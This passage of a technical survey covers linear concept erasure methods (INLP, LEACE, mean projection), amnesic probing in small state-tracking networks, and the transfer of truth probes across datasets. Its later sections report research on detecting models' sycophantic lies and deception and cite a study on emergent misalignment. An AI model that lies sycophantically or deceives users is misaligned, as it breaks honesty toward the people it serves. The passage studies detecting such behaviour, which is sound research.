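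In the ideal case, where every round finds the best probe for what remains, the direction found in round k is a linear combination of Σ⁻¹δ, Σ⁻²δ, …, Σ⁻ᵏδ, and the run ends once δ itself is such a combination. The number of rounds therefore equals the number of distinct variances among the principal components of Σ along which δ has a nonzero part. In the example, the variances are 1.8 and 0.2, so the run takes two rounds. If the noise had the same variance in every direction, it would take one. Real activations vary by a different amount along each component, so an ideal run could last for hundreds of rounds, although accuracy would be close to chance long before the end. Depending on the shape of the noise, a concept that moves the mean along a single line can produce a run of any length up to the number of dimensions.

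Another reason is that INLP is usually run with support vector machines. As Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out, a maximum-margin direction does not depend on the many examples well inside each class, even though those examples largely determine the class mean.

The GloVe experiment is unusually clear because Ravfogel and colleagues assigned the labels themselves, using the he–she direction. A probe along that direction is therefore perfect by construction, and the concept has one dimension by definition. The he–she difference was among the ten hand-picked directions, but accuracy was still 80.7% after all ten were deleted. Other parts of a word's vector correlate with its he–she component, so they still differed between the classes on average.

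A long run of decodable directions therefore shows that each deleted probe missed part of the mean difference. It doesn't show that the concept has that many dimensions, and neither do the twenty CCS probes. The later directions still matter to someone who wants a fair classifier, since a classifier could use any of them to infer gender. But one deletion along δ removes the linear signal from all of them.

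### Many edits that equalize the means

The theorem says which difference has to go but leaves open what happens to the rest of the activation. Let μ be the overall mean. For any vector a with a·δ ≠ 0, the edit

h′ = h − [a·(h − μ) / (a·δ)] δ

makes the class means equal. The vector a determines how much of δ to subtract from each activation. Choosing a = δ gives mean projection, up to a constant shift.

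LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses the best probe, a = Σ⁻¹δ. It measures the concept along the probe direction but moves the activation along the difference of means, whereas a round of INLP uses the probe direction for both. Belrose and colleagues proved that LEACE changes the activations least in mean square among all affine edits that make the concept undetectable to linear probes.

The table applies each method to the two-coordinate example, with classes of equal size and coordinates measured from the overall mean.

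| Edit | Activation afterwards | Accuracy of a new probe | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | Only the component along (4, 5) | 76% | 1.59 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 50% | 4.25 |
| Mean projection | (0, h₂) | 50% | 3.25 |
| LEACE | (0.8h₂, h₂) | 50% | 2.61 |

LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best estimate from the second, so it keeps the noise the two share.

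These differences matter when a network uses the edited activations. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of seven language models. They compared LEACE with SAL, an orthogonal projection that is equivalent to mean projection when there are two classes. In LLaMA-7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. A model that predicted tokens only from their overall frequency would have a loss of 2.90. SAL did more damage than LEACE in all seven models, although both methods guarantee linear erasure. Testing SAL alone would have exaggerated how much the models depend on parts of speech.

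Erasure is therefore also underdetermined, since many edits are equally effective at stopping linear probes from detecting the concept but affect the model differently. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces a one-step method called SPLICE, cited in later papers as SPLINCE, which uses this freedom to preserve the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label, such as a person's profession, while erasing the concept. If the task has two classes whose means differ by τ, this amounts to choosing a with a·τ = 0, which is possible unless τ is parallel to δ. Among the edits that meet both conditions, SPLICE makes the smallest change.

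The same paper proves that choosing between LEACE, SAL and SPLICE makes no difference to the predictions of a new linear classifier fitted without a penalty. All three methods collapse the same subspace, so an invertible linear map turns the output of one into the output of another. The choice matters if the classifier is fitted with a penalty, or if the output goes to something that isn't retrained, such as the later layers of a frozen network.

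### Concepts with several classes

The means of k classes span at most k − 1 dimensions once the overall mean is subtracted, so k − 1 deletions are always enough. INLP typically makes many more. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove linguistic properties from BERT, stopping when a new classifier's accuracy came within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer reran three of the six experiments.

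| Property | Classes | Deletions that suffice | INLP, Elazar and colleagues | INLP, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 41 | 40 | 738 | 779 |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 44 | 585 | 765 |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 11 | 264 | 240 |
| Type of named entity | 19 | 18 | 133 | – |
| Start of a phrase | 2 | 1 | 36 | – |
| End of a phrase | 2 | 1 | 22 | – |

The counts for INLP are the number of rounds multiplied by the number of weight vectors per round, so they are upper limits on the dimensions removed. BERT has only 768 dimensions, so 779 deletions cannot all be independent. But Belrose and colleagues found a similar gap in the number of dimensions actually removed. For 18 part-of-speech tags, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one, while LEACE removed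 17 dimensions.

After so many deletions, we can no longer learn much about the concept from the model's behaviour. BERT normally predicted 94% of words correctly in the setting that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested. Its accuracy fell to 9% when they used INLP to delete syntactic relations, and to 5% when they deleted the same number of random directions. With LEACE it fell to 87%, compared with 94% for random directions, so we can learn something about syntax from that drop. The choice of method can also change which layer seems to matter most for a concept. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

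### Finite samples

Mean projection and LEACE estimate δ from a sample, so they make the class means equal in that sample but leave a small difference in the population. Suppose the activations have 768 dimensions, the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction, and the true class means are 3 apart. With 5,000 examples per class, the estimated δ typically points about 10 degrees away from the true one. Deleting the estimated direction leaves the population means about 0.54 apart, and the best linear probe would still be right 61% of the time.

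A probe refitted to the same sample cannot find this remainder, because the sample means coincide. He, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that chance performance on the data used to fit LEACE is guaranteed by construction, so it is no evidence about new data. A proper test trains the new probe on examples that were not used to fit the erasure.

Sampling noise also makes INLP take more rounds. Removing a direction at an angle θ to the mean difference δ leaves a fraction sin θ of δ. If noisy weights on low-variance coordinates have tilted the probe 84 degrees away from δ, as in the earlier example, 99.5% of the difference remains after the first round.

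Erasure can also leave a trace of the labels in the transformed data. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (Johansson, 2024) proves this for mean projection. After the projection, the two class means in the dataset coincide. Holding out one example moves its class mean away from it, so the example is now closer to the mean of the other class. A classifier that picks the nearer mean therefore gets every held-out example wrong, unless the example sits exactly on its class mean, which is unlikely.

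Experiments with INLP on product reviews showed the same pattern. Cross-validated accuracy fell far below chance, and with word-count features it fell almost to zero within a few rounds. Examples tended to have nearest neighbours with the opposite label, especially when there were many more dimensions than examples. Johansson could often recover the original grouping perfectly by sorting the examples into two sets so that the members within each set were as unlike each other as possible. This worked even on random vectors with random labels, where there was no concept to remove.

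Accuracy below chance after erasure means that the erasure and the test used some of the same data, not that the erasure was especially thorough. Fitting the projection on separate examples avoids this problem.

### What survives linear erasure

Equal means over a whole dataset do not imply equal means within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noted that a classifier might fail to detect gender across all biographies but succeed among those of nurses. For a two-class concept associated with a two-class task, He and colleagues prove that linearly erasing the concept both over the whole dataset and within each task class also erases the task label. Suppose the mean is m₁ in one task class and m₀ in the other, regardless of the concept. The overall mean for each value of the concept is then a mixture of m₁ and m₀. Because concept and task are associated, the two mixtures have different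 proportions, so they are equal only if m₁ = m₀, which means the task label is linearly erased too.

The predicted leak appeared in chest X-rays, where the concept was the presence of a chest tube and the task was to diagnose a collapsed lung. After LEACE, detecting the tube across the whole dataset worked less well than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but the tube was still detectable among images with the same diagnosis.

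Classes with equal means can still differ in ways that no linear probe can use. If a coordinate is always 0 in one class and equally often 2 and −2 in the other, its mean is 0 in both, but its absolute value is 0 in the first class and 2 in the second. No such differences remained in the two-coordinate example, because the classes were normal with the same covariance, but they can remain in real data. A small neural network still distinguished male from female GloVe words with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP, and with 81.6% after mean projection. One nonlinear classifier's failure to find such information is weak evidence that none remains, since a support vector machine with a radial kernel performed at chance on the same INLP output.

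Measures that don't use a classifier can also show that traces of a concept remain after removal. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, removed gender from BERT's word representations with another linear method. A linear probe's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, but a standard score for how strongly words associate with stereotypes about career and family fell only from 1.17 to 1.13. Male-leaning and female-leaning words also still clustered separately almost as much as before.

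Removing nonlinear information by projection takes far more than one direction. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) first applied a version of LEACE to BERT's representations of biographies, then searched for a projection that would make the whole distributions for men and women match. Keeping 150 of the 768 dimensions reduced a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for guessing. Its accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.0% to 65.5%.

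The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that a linear probe cannot detect. If a model's behavior does not change after linear erasure, the model may not have used the concept, or it may still be using it in a form that the erasure did not remove.

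## Deleting the probe's direction and refitting: state tracking in small models

Roger fitted new probes after deleting old directions but did not run the models on the altered activations. Jiang did both, in small networks trained on tasks whose correct answers can be computed. Researchers commonly delete a probe's direction while the model runs and measure how much worse the model does. They take a large drop as evidence that the model needs the concept and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang also fitted a new probe to the activations after the deletion. It almost always did as well as the original, so the deletion had not removed the concept.

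### Three tasks with a running answer

Each task requires the network to track a state as it reads. In parity, the input is a string of zeros and ones, and after each symbol the network must output whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In permutation composition, each symbol either swaps two of three objects or rotates all three, and the network must output which of the six possible orders the objects are currently in. In bracket depth, the input is a string with two types of bracket, and the network must output the number still open, from 0 to 10.

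Jiang trained networks with four layers and 128-dimensional activations on 50,000 strings of 40 symbols per task. The five architectures were a transformer, two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU) that update an internal state after each symbol, and two more recent designs (Mamba and Mamba-2) that also carry a state forward. Jiang trained each of the 15 combinations of task and architecture with four random seeds, for a total of 60 networks.

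Jiang fitted a logistic regression at every layer to predict the correct answer at the current position. The concept is therefore the answer itself, which a network that solves the task must represent by the last layer. This makes the tasks a good test of the method, because any measurement that implies the network doesn't need the concept at the last layer is wrong.

Jiang intervened at the shallowest layer where the probe came within half a percentage point of its best accuracy. For parity and permutations, this was nearly always the last layer. The rule matters for bracket depth, where several layers tie at 100%. Picking the most accurate layer would select Mamba's third layer with two seeds and its fourth with the other two. Deleting the probe's direction lowers accuracy by 12 to 14% in the third layer and not at all in the fourth, so the choice between tied layers could be mistaken for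 a difference between networks.

### The fresh probe recovers

In the transformer's first layer on bracket depth, the original probe and a fresh probe trained after the deletion both had an accuracy of 1.000. In Mamba's last layer on parity, the original probe's accuracy was 0.987 and the fresh probe's was 0.988. After one deletion, the fresh probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of the 60 networks. The other two were Mamba networks trained on parity, and the difference was large in only one of them.

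A probe for more than two classes has several weight vectors, so deleting a single direction may be too little. Jiang therefore also deleted all the directions the probe uses to tell the classes apart, five for permutations and ten for bracket depth. Newly fitted probes still recovered their accuracy, as expected given that INLP usually takes many rounds.

The effect on the networks' answers varied much more. On parity and permutations, deleting one direction reduced accuracy above chance by 0 to 4.9%, for every architecture and string length. On bracket depth, the reduction was close to a third. These figures are not entirely certain, because an appendix to the same paper gives losses of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer on parity, and Jiang does not explain the difference. The refit results don't depend on which figures are right.

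### What a drop in performance can show

A near-zero drop is uninformative because the network may read the concept along other directions, as in the example with two copies. We can be sure the network does this for parity. The last layer feeds little more than a final normalization and an output layer, which is close to a linear classifier for parity. If the output layer had read parity only along the probe's direction, deleting that direction would have reduced the network to guessing.

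*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) had described the same two-copy problem and looked for redundancy in BERT. They estimated how much information the activations carry about a word's depth in the sentence's syntax tree. The first half of the 768 coordinates carried 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the second half 2.6, and all of them together 2.7, so the two halves carry mostly the same information. To address this, they hid a random subset of the coordinates from the probe at each training step, which pushes it to use every copy. Edits based on these probes affected a question-answering version of BERT in which edits based on earlier probes had shown no effect.

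If a fresh probe still decodes the concept perfectly, the concept's absence can't have made the network fail. Jiang concludes from this that a large drop is uninformative too, but it does show that the later layers depend on the probe's direction in particular. Jiang compared each probe direction with random directions along which the activations varied about equally, and deleting those caused a drop of at most 0.4%. The large drop doesn't show whether the later layers read the concept from the probe's direction or something else that the direction also carries, or whether a network that had lost the concept altogether would fail.

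In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) also object to the refit check itself. They point out that the aim is to explain what an existing model's layers already use, not what a newly trained probe could recover, and the later layers can't refit themselves after a deletion. They therefore tested interventions on BERT with probes trained beforehand on separate, unaltered activations. Even by this standard, INLP removed the grammatical number of a sentence's subject poorly, scoring 0.33 for completeness on a scale from 0 to 1. A related method that uses the same kind of classifiers to push the activation towards the opposite number scored 1.00. Canby and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is the goal of removal, because no real sentence has a subject without a number, so it is unclear what the altered activation should look like.

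Given this objection, a successful refit shows that information remains, but not that the network can use it. Still, unchanged behaviour is evidence that a network doesn't use a concept only if the deletion made the concept unavailable, and a refit can show that it did not. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a truth probe. Truth was still fully decodable after one direction was deleted, so the unchanged behaviour supported no causal conclusion.

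### Amnesic probing

To make the concept unavailable, Jiang ran INLP at the chosen layer, then ran the network with all the directions INLP found deleted and measured the loss. As a control, Jiang deleted a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Elazar and colleagues introduced both the test and this control in 2020. They called the method amnesic probing because it makes a model "forget" a property.

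Their main finding was that how well a probe decodes a property is a poor guide to how important that property is to the model. A linear probe on BERT detected the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information barely changed the accuracy of BERT's word predictions, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Probe accuracy was lower for syntactic relations, at 76%, yet erasing them reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 7%. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure was close to zero.

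Even then, the random control worked poorly for the largest erasures. For syntactic relations, deleting the same number of random directions reduced BERT's accuracy to 12%, close to the 7% after INLP. For fine-grained parts of speech, the control seemed to work, with accuracy at 12% after INLP and 56% after random deletions. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated that experiment, INLP deleted more directions, and accuracy was 15% after INLP and 5% after random deletions, which reverses the conclusion. With mean projection, which needed only 45 deletions, accuracy was 65%, compared with 94% after random deletions.

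In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the erased property's true labels and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property can account for the drop in accuracy. This control would be useless on Jiang's tasks, because the property's label is the answer the model has to produce.

### What erasing a subspace costs

Jiang allowed INLP at most 100 deletions. The table gives means over four seeds for parity and permutations, with standard deviations for the number of deletions and the loss from the probe subspace. A loss of 0 means the network's accuracy did not change, and a loss of 1 means it fell to chance. An asterisk marks combinations that reached the 100-deletion limit before a probe fell to chance. Chance is 0.5 for parity and about 0.17 for permutations.

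| Task | Network | Directions deleted | Fresh probe's accuracy | Loss, probe subspace | Loss, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 ± 7* | 0.656 | 0.945 ± 0.053 | 0.001 |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 ± 35 | 0.512 | 0.464 ± 0.396 | 0.000 |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 ± 9 | 0.517 | 0.972 ± 0.033 | 0.000 |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 ± 0* | 0.859 | 0.965 ± 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Parity | GRU | 100 ± 0* | 0.646 | 0.779 ± 0.404 | 0.024 |
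| Permutations | Transformer | 96 ± 8* | 0.194 | 0.968 ± 0.010 | 0.039 |
| Permutations | Mamba | 97 ± 6* | 0.222 | 0.974 ± 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Permutations | Mamba-2 | 77 ± 2 | 0.184 | 0.981 ± 0.011 | 0.021 |
| Permutations | LSTM | 100 ± 0* | 0.561 | 0.925 ± 0.078 | 0.000 |
| Permutations | GRU | 100 ± 0* | 0.349 | 0.853 ± 0.093 | 0.028 |

In nine of the ten combinations, the networks lost between 0.78 and 0.98 of their above-chance accuracy, while deleting random subspaces removed at most 0.039. Someone who deleted only the probe's direction would have concluded that these networks hardly use the concept.

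Many of the erasures were incomplete, though. On the bracket-depth task, 12 of the 15 combinations reached the limit on deletions. In the LSTM trained on parity, a fresh probe was still right 86% of the time after 100 deletions, yet the network had lost nearly all of its performance on the task. By Jiang's own argument, that loss doesn't establish that the network needs parity, since a probe could still read parity from the activations. Jiang notes that the loss from incomplete erasure is a lower bound on the loss from complete erasure. But part of that loss may come from removing other information, so it isn't a lower bound on the network's dependence on the concept.

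The spread across seeds is also wide. For the GRU on parity, the mean of 0.779 and standard deviation of 0.404 are consistent with three networks losing almost everything and the fourth losing less than a fifth. In one GRU network, parity was already decodable in the first layer, so Jiang's rule would have placed the erasure there. The later layers may have been able to recompute parity.

### When random deletions do damage

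Bracket depth is harder to interpret, because all five architectures reached the limit and deleting 100 random directions did a lot of damage by itself. Jiang therefore compares the losses after 32 deletions.

| Network | Loss, 32 probe directions | Loss, 32 random directions | Loss, 100 probe directions | Loss, 100 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.829 | 0.038 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
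| Mamba | 0.564 | 0.032 | 0.699 | 0.307 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.672 | 0.010 | 0.850 | 0.354 |
| LSTM | 0.571 | 0.281 | 0.857 | 0.631 |
| GRU | 0.726 | 0.140 | 0.904 | 0.641 |

At 32 deletions, the difference between deleting the probe's directions and deleting random ones is clear for the transformer and the two Mamba designs, and less clear for the recurrent networks. But these deletions don't fully erase depth. Even after 100 deletions, fresh probes had an accuracy of 0.31 to 0.45, compared with 0.24 for guessing from the position in the string. So the 32-direction result shows that the probe's directions matter more than random ones, but not what happens when depth is unavailable.

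### The network that still solved the task

In one Mamba network trained on parity, INLP needed only 23 deletions to bring a fresh probe's accuracy down to 0.514, which is practically chance. The network still solved the task as well as before. It is the only network in the study where erasure succeeded and performance didn't fall at all.

Jiang does not explain how the network could still tell odd from even after the erasure when a fresh probe could not. The erasure was in the last layer, which is usually followed only by a normalization and a linear output layer. If that was the case here, the normalization divides the activation by its overall size r, so the network's choice between odd and even depends on whether a·h′/r exceeds some threshold, where a is a fixed vector and h′ the erased activation. If the threshold is zero, dividing by r can't change the choice, so the output layer would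 be an accurate linear probe on the erased activations, and a fresh probe should have found one. With any other threshold, the choice also depends on r, which isn't a linear function of the activation. The network may therefore have read parity partly from the activation's size. Alternatively, the activations in the running network may have differed from those on which Jiang fitted the fresh probe.

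### Is the subspace the concept's own?

The 70 to 100 directions that INLP deleted span most of a 128-dimensional layer, so it would be odd to call all of them the representation of parity. Linear erasure requires deleting only one direction for parity and at most ten for the other tasks. INLP deleted more because its probes repeatedly captured only part of the difference between the class means.

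Those extra directions can carry other information the network needs. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that deleting them can remove this information even in very favourable conditions. Suppose some coordinates depend on the concept, the others serve only the main task, and the concept's coordinates alone separate the classes perfectly. A maximum-margin probe still gives weight to the task's coordinates if they help to separate the examples nearest the boundary, because this widens the margin. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the task's coordinates, later rounds can't repair them, and enough rounds can destroy the whole representation. In the paper's experiments, INLP removed more of the task's information as the correlation between concept and task rose, until the task classifier did no better than chance.

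A random subspace of equal size only partly controls for this, because it matches the number of directions but not their content. On average, deleting k random directions out of d removes a fraction k/d of the squared length of any fixed vector, such as the difference between two class means. Deleting 100 random directions out of 128 therefore leaves about 22% of it, which was evidently enough for parity. The comparison becomes very easy to pass in wide models. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) deleted single directions for 472 concept-model pairs and found that a concept's own direction reduced the separation between classes about 2,550 times as much as a random one. It also shows that this ratio grows in proportion to model width, simply because a random direction removes about 1/d of the squared length.

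Finding that deleting a random subspace does no harm also doesn't show that the chosen subspace is specific to the concept. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned a language model on bad advice in a narrow area, which can make a model behave badly in general. Deleting a particular subspace throughout training reduced the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and deleting a random subspace of the same size had no effect. But deleting the chosen subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

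For parity and permutations, damage to other information matters less, because the last layer has to supply only the answer. But the result is almost guaranteed, because if no linear classifier can find the answer in the last layer, a linear output layer generally can't either. Complete erasure should therefore eliminate nearly all of the network's accuracy. The large drops in accuracy confirm that the method works where the outcome is known in advance, but they are little help in understanding how the networks compute parity. Most of the interesting questions are about earlier layers, where a large erasure is more likely to damage other information as well.

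### Larger, pretrained models

Jiang also fine-tuned two small pretrained language models on the tasks, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M, and raised the limit to 256 deletions out of 768 dimensions. On parity, erasure removed 0.71 of Pythia's above-chance accuracy and 0.89 of Mamba's, while deleting random subspaces removed 0.02 and 0.01. Only 4 of the 16 erasures reached chance. On bracket depth, random deletions removed 0.42 of Pythia's above-chance accuracy, so the comparison between erasure and random deletion is weaker again.

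Mamba-130M has the most misleading single-direction result in the study. Deleting its parity probe's direction reduced performance by only 0.02%. The activations varied no more along that direction than along a random one, so the deletion barely changed them. But replacing the entire second-to-last-layer activation at one position with the one from a different string moved the output score 97.5% of the way to its value for that string, so the activation there almost determines the answer.

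On bracket depth, the layer with the best probe also differed from the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. Pythia's probe was most accurate in the last of its 12 layers (98.8%), but the largest loss, 30%, was in the eighth. In Mamba, the probe in the last of 24 layers was 99.0% accurate and deleting its direction caused a loss of 0.7%, while the largest loss, 46%, was four layers earlier. An earlier version of the analysis had found no such layer in Mamba, because Jiang had fitted the probe to one internal quantity and made the deletion in another. Mamba's software returns a layer's output in two parts, and their sum is the quantity that a transformer layer passes on.

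Deleting only the differences between class means would be a more precise test of all these models. Jiang did not try this, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' results on BERT suggest that with such a small deletion, the random control would be harmless even for bracket depth.

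## Truth probes trained on different datasets

Each of Jiang's networks learned one task from one kind of string, but a researcher who wants to detect a language model's false statements can train a probe on many kinds of data, such as trivia questions, arithmetic, sentences about cities and transcripts of deception. If the model represents truth the same way across these datasets, probes trained on any one of them should find roughly the same direction and work on the others. They often don't, and researchers disagree about what this implies.

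Most of the studies below report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a perfectly reversed one.

### Seven tasks and seven directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge (Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA), reading comprehension, biology, and two levels of school mathematics. Another model call marked each answer right or wrong. For each dataset, they fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights to predict the mark from the last layer's 3,584-dimensional activation at the end of the answer.

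Probes trained on any of the three general-knowledge datasets also worked on the other two, while the biology and mathematics probes mostly worked only on their own subjects. The cosine between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes was above 0.7, but for most pairs it was below 0.5, which the paper calls near-orthogonal. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, however, and in 3,584 dimensions it is about 30 standard deviations above the mean for random directions. Probes with higher cosines transferred better to each other's datasets. The correlation was 0.59, so the cosine accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

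Azizian and colleagues also fitted probes with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which sets most weights to zero. These probes were about as accurate, but most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of their nonzero coordinates. They then built a probe for each task as a weighted sum of the other six tasks' probes, using the target task's labels to choose the six coefficients. These combined probes performed worse than unrestricted ones. They concluded that language models probably have several geometries of truth, which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

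The transfer failures are real and matter to anyone who wants to train a probe on trivia and use it on mathematics, but the geometric evidence is weaker. In the two-copy example, a penalty on absolute weights is the same for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), so a tiny difference between datasets can move all the weight from one copy to the other. Two probes can therefore use separate coordinates and still read the same information. The weighted sums had a similar problem, because they covered only six of 3,584 dimensions and each of the six directions was one of many that would have fitted its task.

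One of the paper's own results also counts against "irreconcilable". A single probe trained on all seven tasks performed only slightly worse than the seven separate probes, and adding up the separate weight vectors worked about as well. Azizian and colleagues take this as evidence of orthogonality, because overlapping probes would interfere. But adding vectors that point in similar directions does no harm either.

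### Why nearly orthogonal probes can transfer

Ying and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and found much better transfer. Their main datasets contained true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. For example, the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. But the ordinary cosine between two probes was close to zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs with excellent transfer.

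Except for the ethical type, each dataset had about 1,200 examples, while the activations had 8,192 dimensions. Sampling noise therefore largely determines a probe's weights along directions in which the activations vary little. The ordinary cosine counts these directions in full, while the covariance-weighted cosine almost ignores them. When Ying and colleagues computed the covariance on the test dataset, a linear fit on the covariance-weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five distributions, the covariance-weighted cosine explained at least 95.7% of the variation, and the ordinary cosine explained between 1.2% and 55.3%.

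Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, later extended the finding to more models and concepts and proved why the relation is so close to a line. A short version of the argument assumes that the test dataset has two classes of equal size and that the scores in each are normally distributed with the same variance. Let s be the distance between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within a class. Then

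AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and r = s/√(4 + s²),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the correlation between the probe's scores and the labels. The covariance-weighted cosine with the best linear probe for the test dataset is r divided by that probe's own r, which is close to 1 if it separates the classes almost perfectly.

| s | r | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
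| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

As s increases, r and AUROC both rise steeply and then level off, so the amount by which AUROC exceeds 0.5 stays nearly proportional to r. For s up to 4, this excess is between 0.55 and 0.60 times r. The relationship becomes less linear if one class is much rarer than the other, because the imbalance changes r but not AUROC.

This derivation also shows that the covariance-weighted cosine has limited use for predicting transfer, despite the 98%, because computing it requires a probe trained on the test dataset. Training that probe requires labels, and anyone who has them can measure transfer directly. The result is still useful because it shows that a near-zero ordinary cosine is very weak evidence about whether two truth probes agree. The failures that Azizian and colleagues found still stand, since those are low AUROCs, and the covariance-weighted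 cosines for the same pairs would presumably be low as well.

### Lies that the probes missed

Ying and colleagues also found that probes trained on the five truth types clearly failed on two datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on each. For the first, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted the response as a sycophantic lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. For the second, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as a lie.

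The second dataset's labels reverse factual truth, so a probe that tracked only whether statements were true would score near 0 on it. In the other direction, the probe trained on the pretend-dishonest prompts scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, as expected if it had partly learned to detect falsehood.

The sycophancy failure is harder to explain away. It was smaller in the base model, before chat training. Probes trained on the truth types other than ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base model, compared with 0.62 in the chat model. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training moves the model's representation of sycophancy away from those of other kinds of falsehood. In two Qwen models, however, they found the same pattern only when they made the probe's penalty 10,000 times as strong, so the conclusion about the model depended on a probe setting.

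*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) attributes the poor transfer to how the probes are fitted. Its own probes for sycophancy and lying also had nearly orthogonal weights, with a cosine of about 0.1. But when the researchers restricted the probes to a smaller shared subspace in a Gemma model, transfer reached 0.83. On this account, a probe fitted to the whole activation mixes the shared signal with features specific to its dataset. This explanation is plausible for Llama too, but a result from a different model and different data can't establish it.

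### Why failed transfer does not rule out a shared direction

A small example shows how a probe can miss a direction shared across datasets. Let y be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. In every dataset, the first coordinate is y plus noise with standard deviation 1. The second coordinate is y plus noise with standard deviation 0.25 in dataset A, but only noise with standard deviation 1 in other datasets. The third coordinate follows the same pattern, with dataset B in place of A. All the noise is normal and independent.

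The first coordinate alone has an AUROC of 0.92 on every dataset. But the best probe for A gives it a weight of 1 and the second coordinate a weight of 16, because the second is much less noisy. The best probe for B gives weights of 1 and 16 to the first and third coordinates. The cosine between these two probes is 0.004, and each is nearly useless on the other's dataset. Someone who saw only these results could easily conclude that A and B have nothing in common, even though the first coordinate is predictive in both.

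The best least-squares probe on the two datasets together is a compromise, with weights of 0.34, 0.32 and 0.32, and it works well on both. The table also covers a version of the example without the shared coordinate, and a new dataset, C, in which only the shared coordinate (if there is one) encodes truth.

| Probe and test data | AUROC with the shared coordinate | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
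| Trained on A, tested on A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained on A, tested on B | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained on A and B, tested on either | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Trained on A and B, tested on C | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Transfer from A to B hardly differs between the two cases, so its failure is weak evidence. The third row shows why the opposite inference is also risky. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets, including both kinds of lying, it did about as well on each as the best single-dataset probe. They conclude that the datasets share common directions. This is correct if a common direction is one that classifies well on every dataset, but a joint probe can do that by adding up signals that are each specific to one dataset. They acknowledge this possibility when they discuss why their general direction steers poorly.

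Some direction will nearly always give true statements a higher average score than false ones in every training dataset. It only needs a positive dot product with each dataset's true-minus-false difference of means, and such a direction exists whenever those differences are linearly independent, as a dozen vectors in 8,192 dimensions almost certainly are. The joint result is therefore remarkable only for the probe's accuracy. Finding out whether the datasets share a signal requires testing the joint probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on, as in the last row.

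### Leaving a dataset out

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with question-answering datasets in *The Confidence Manifold*. They gave each model questions paired with correct and incorrect answers and fitted probes to the activation at the last token. The main dataset was TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The table shows average AUROCs on three other datasets, covering science exams, common sense and fact checking. They left the test dataset out of training for the joint probes.

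| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained jointly, test dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.509 | 0.561 |
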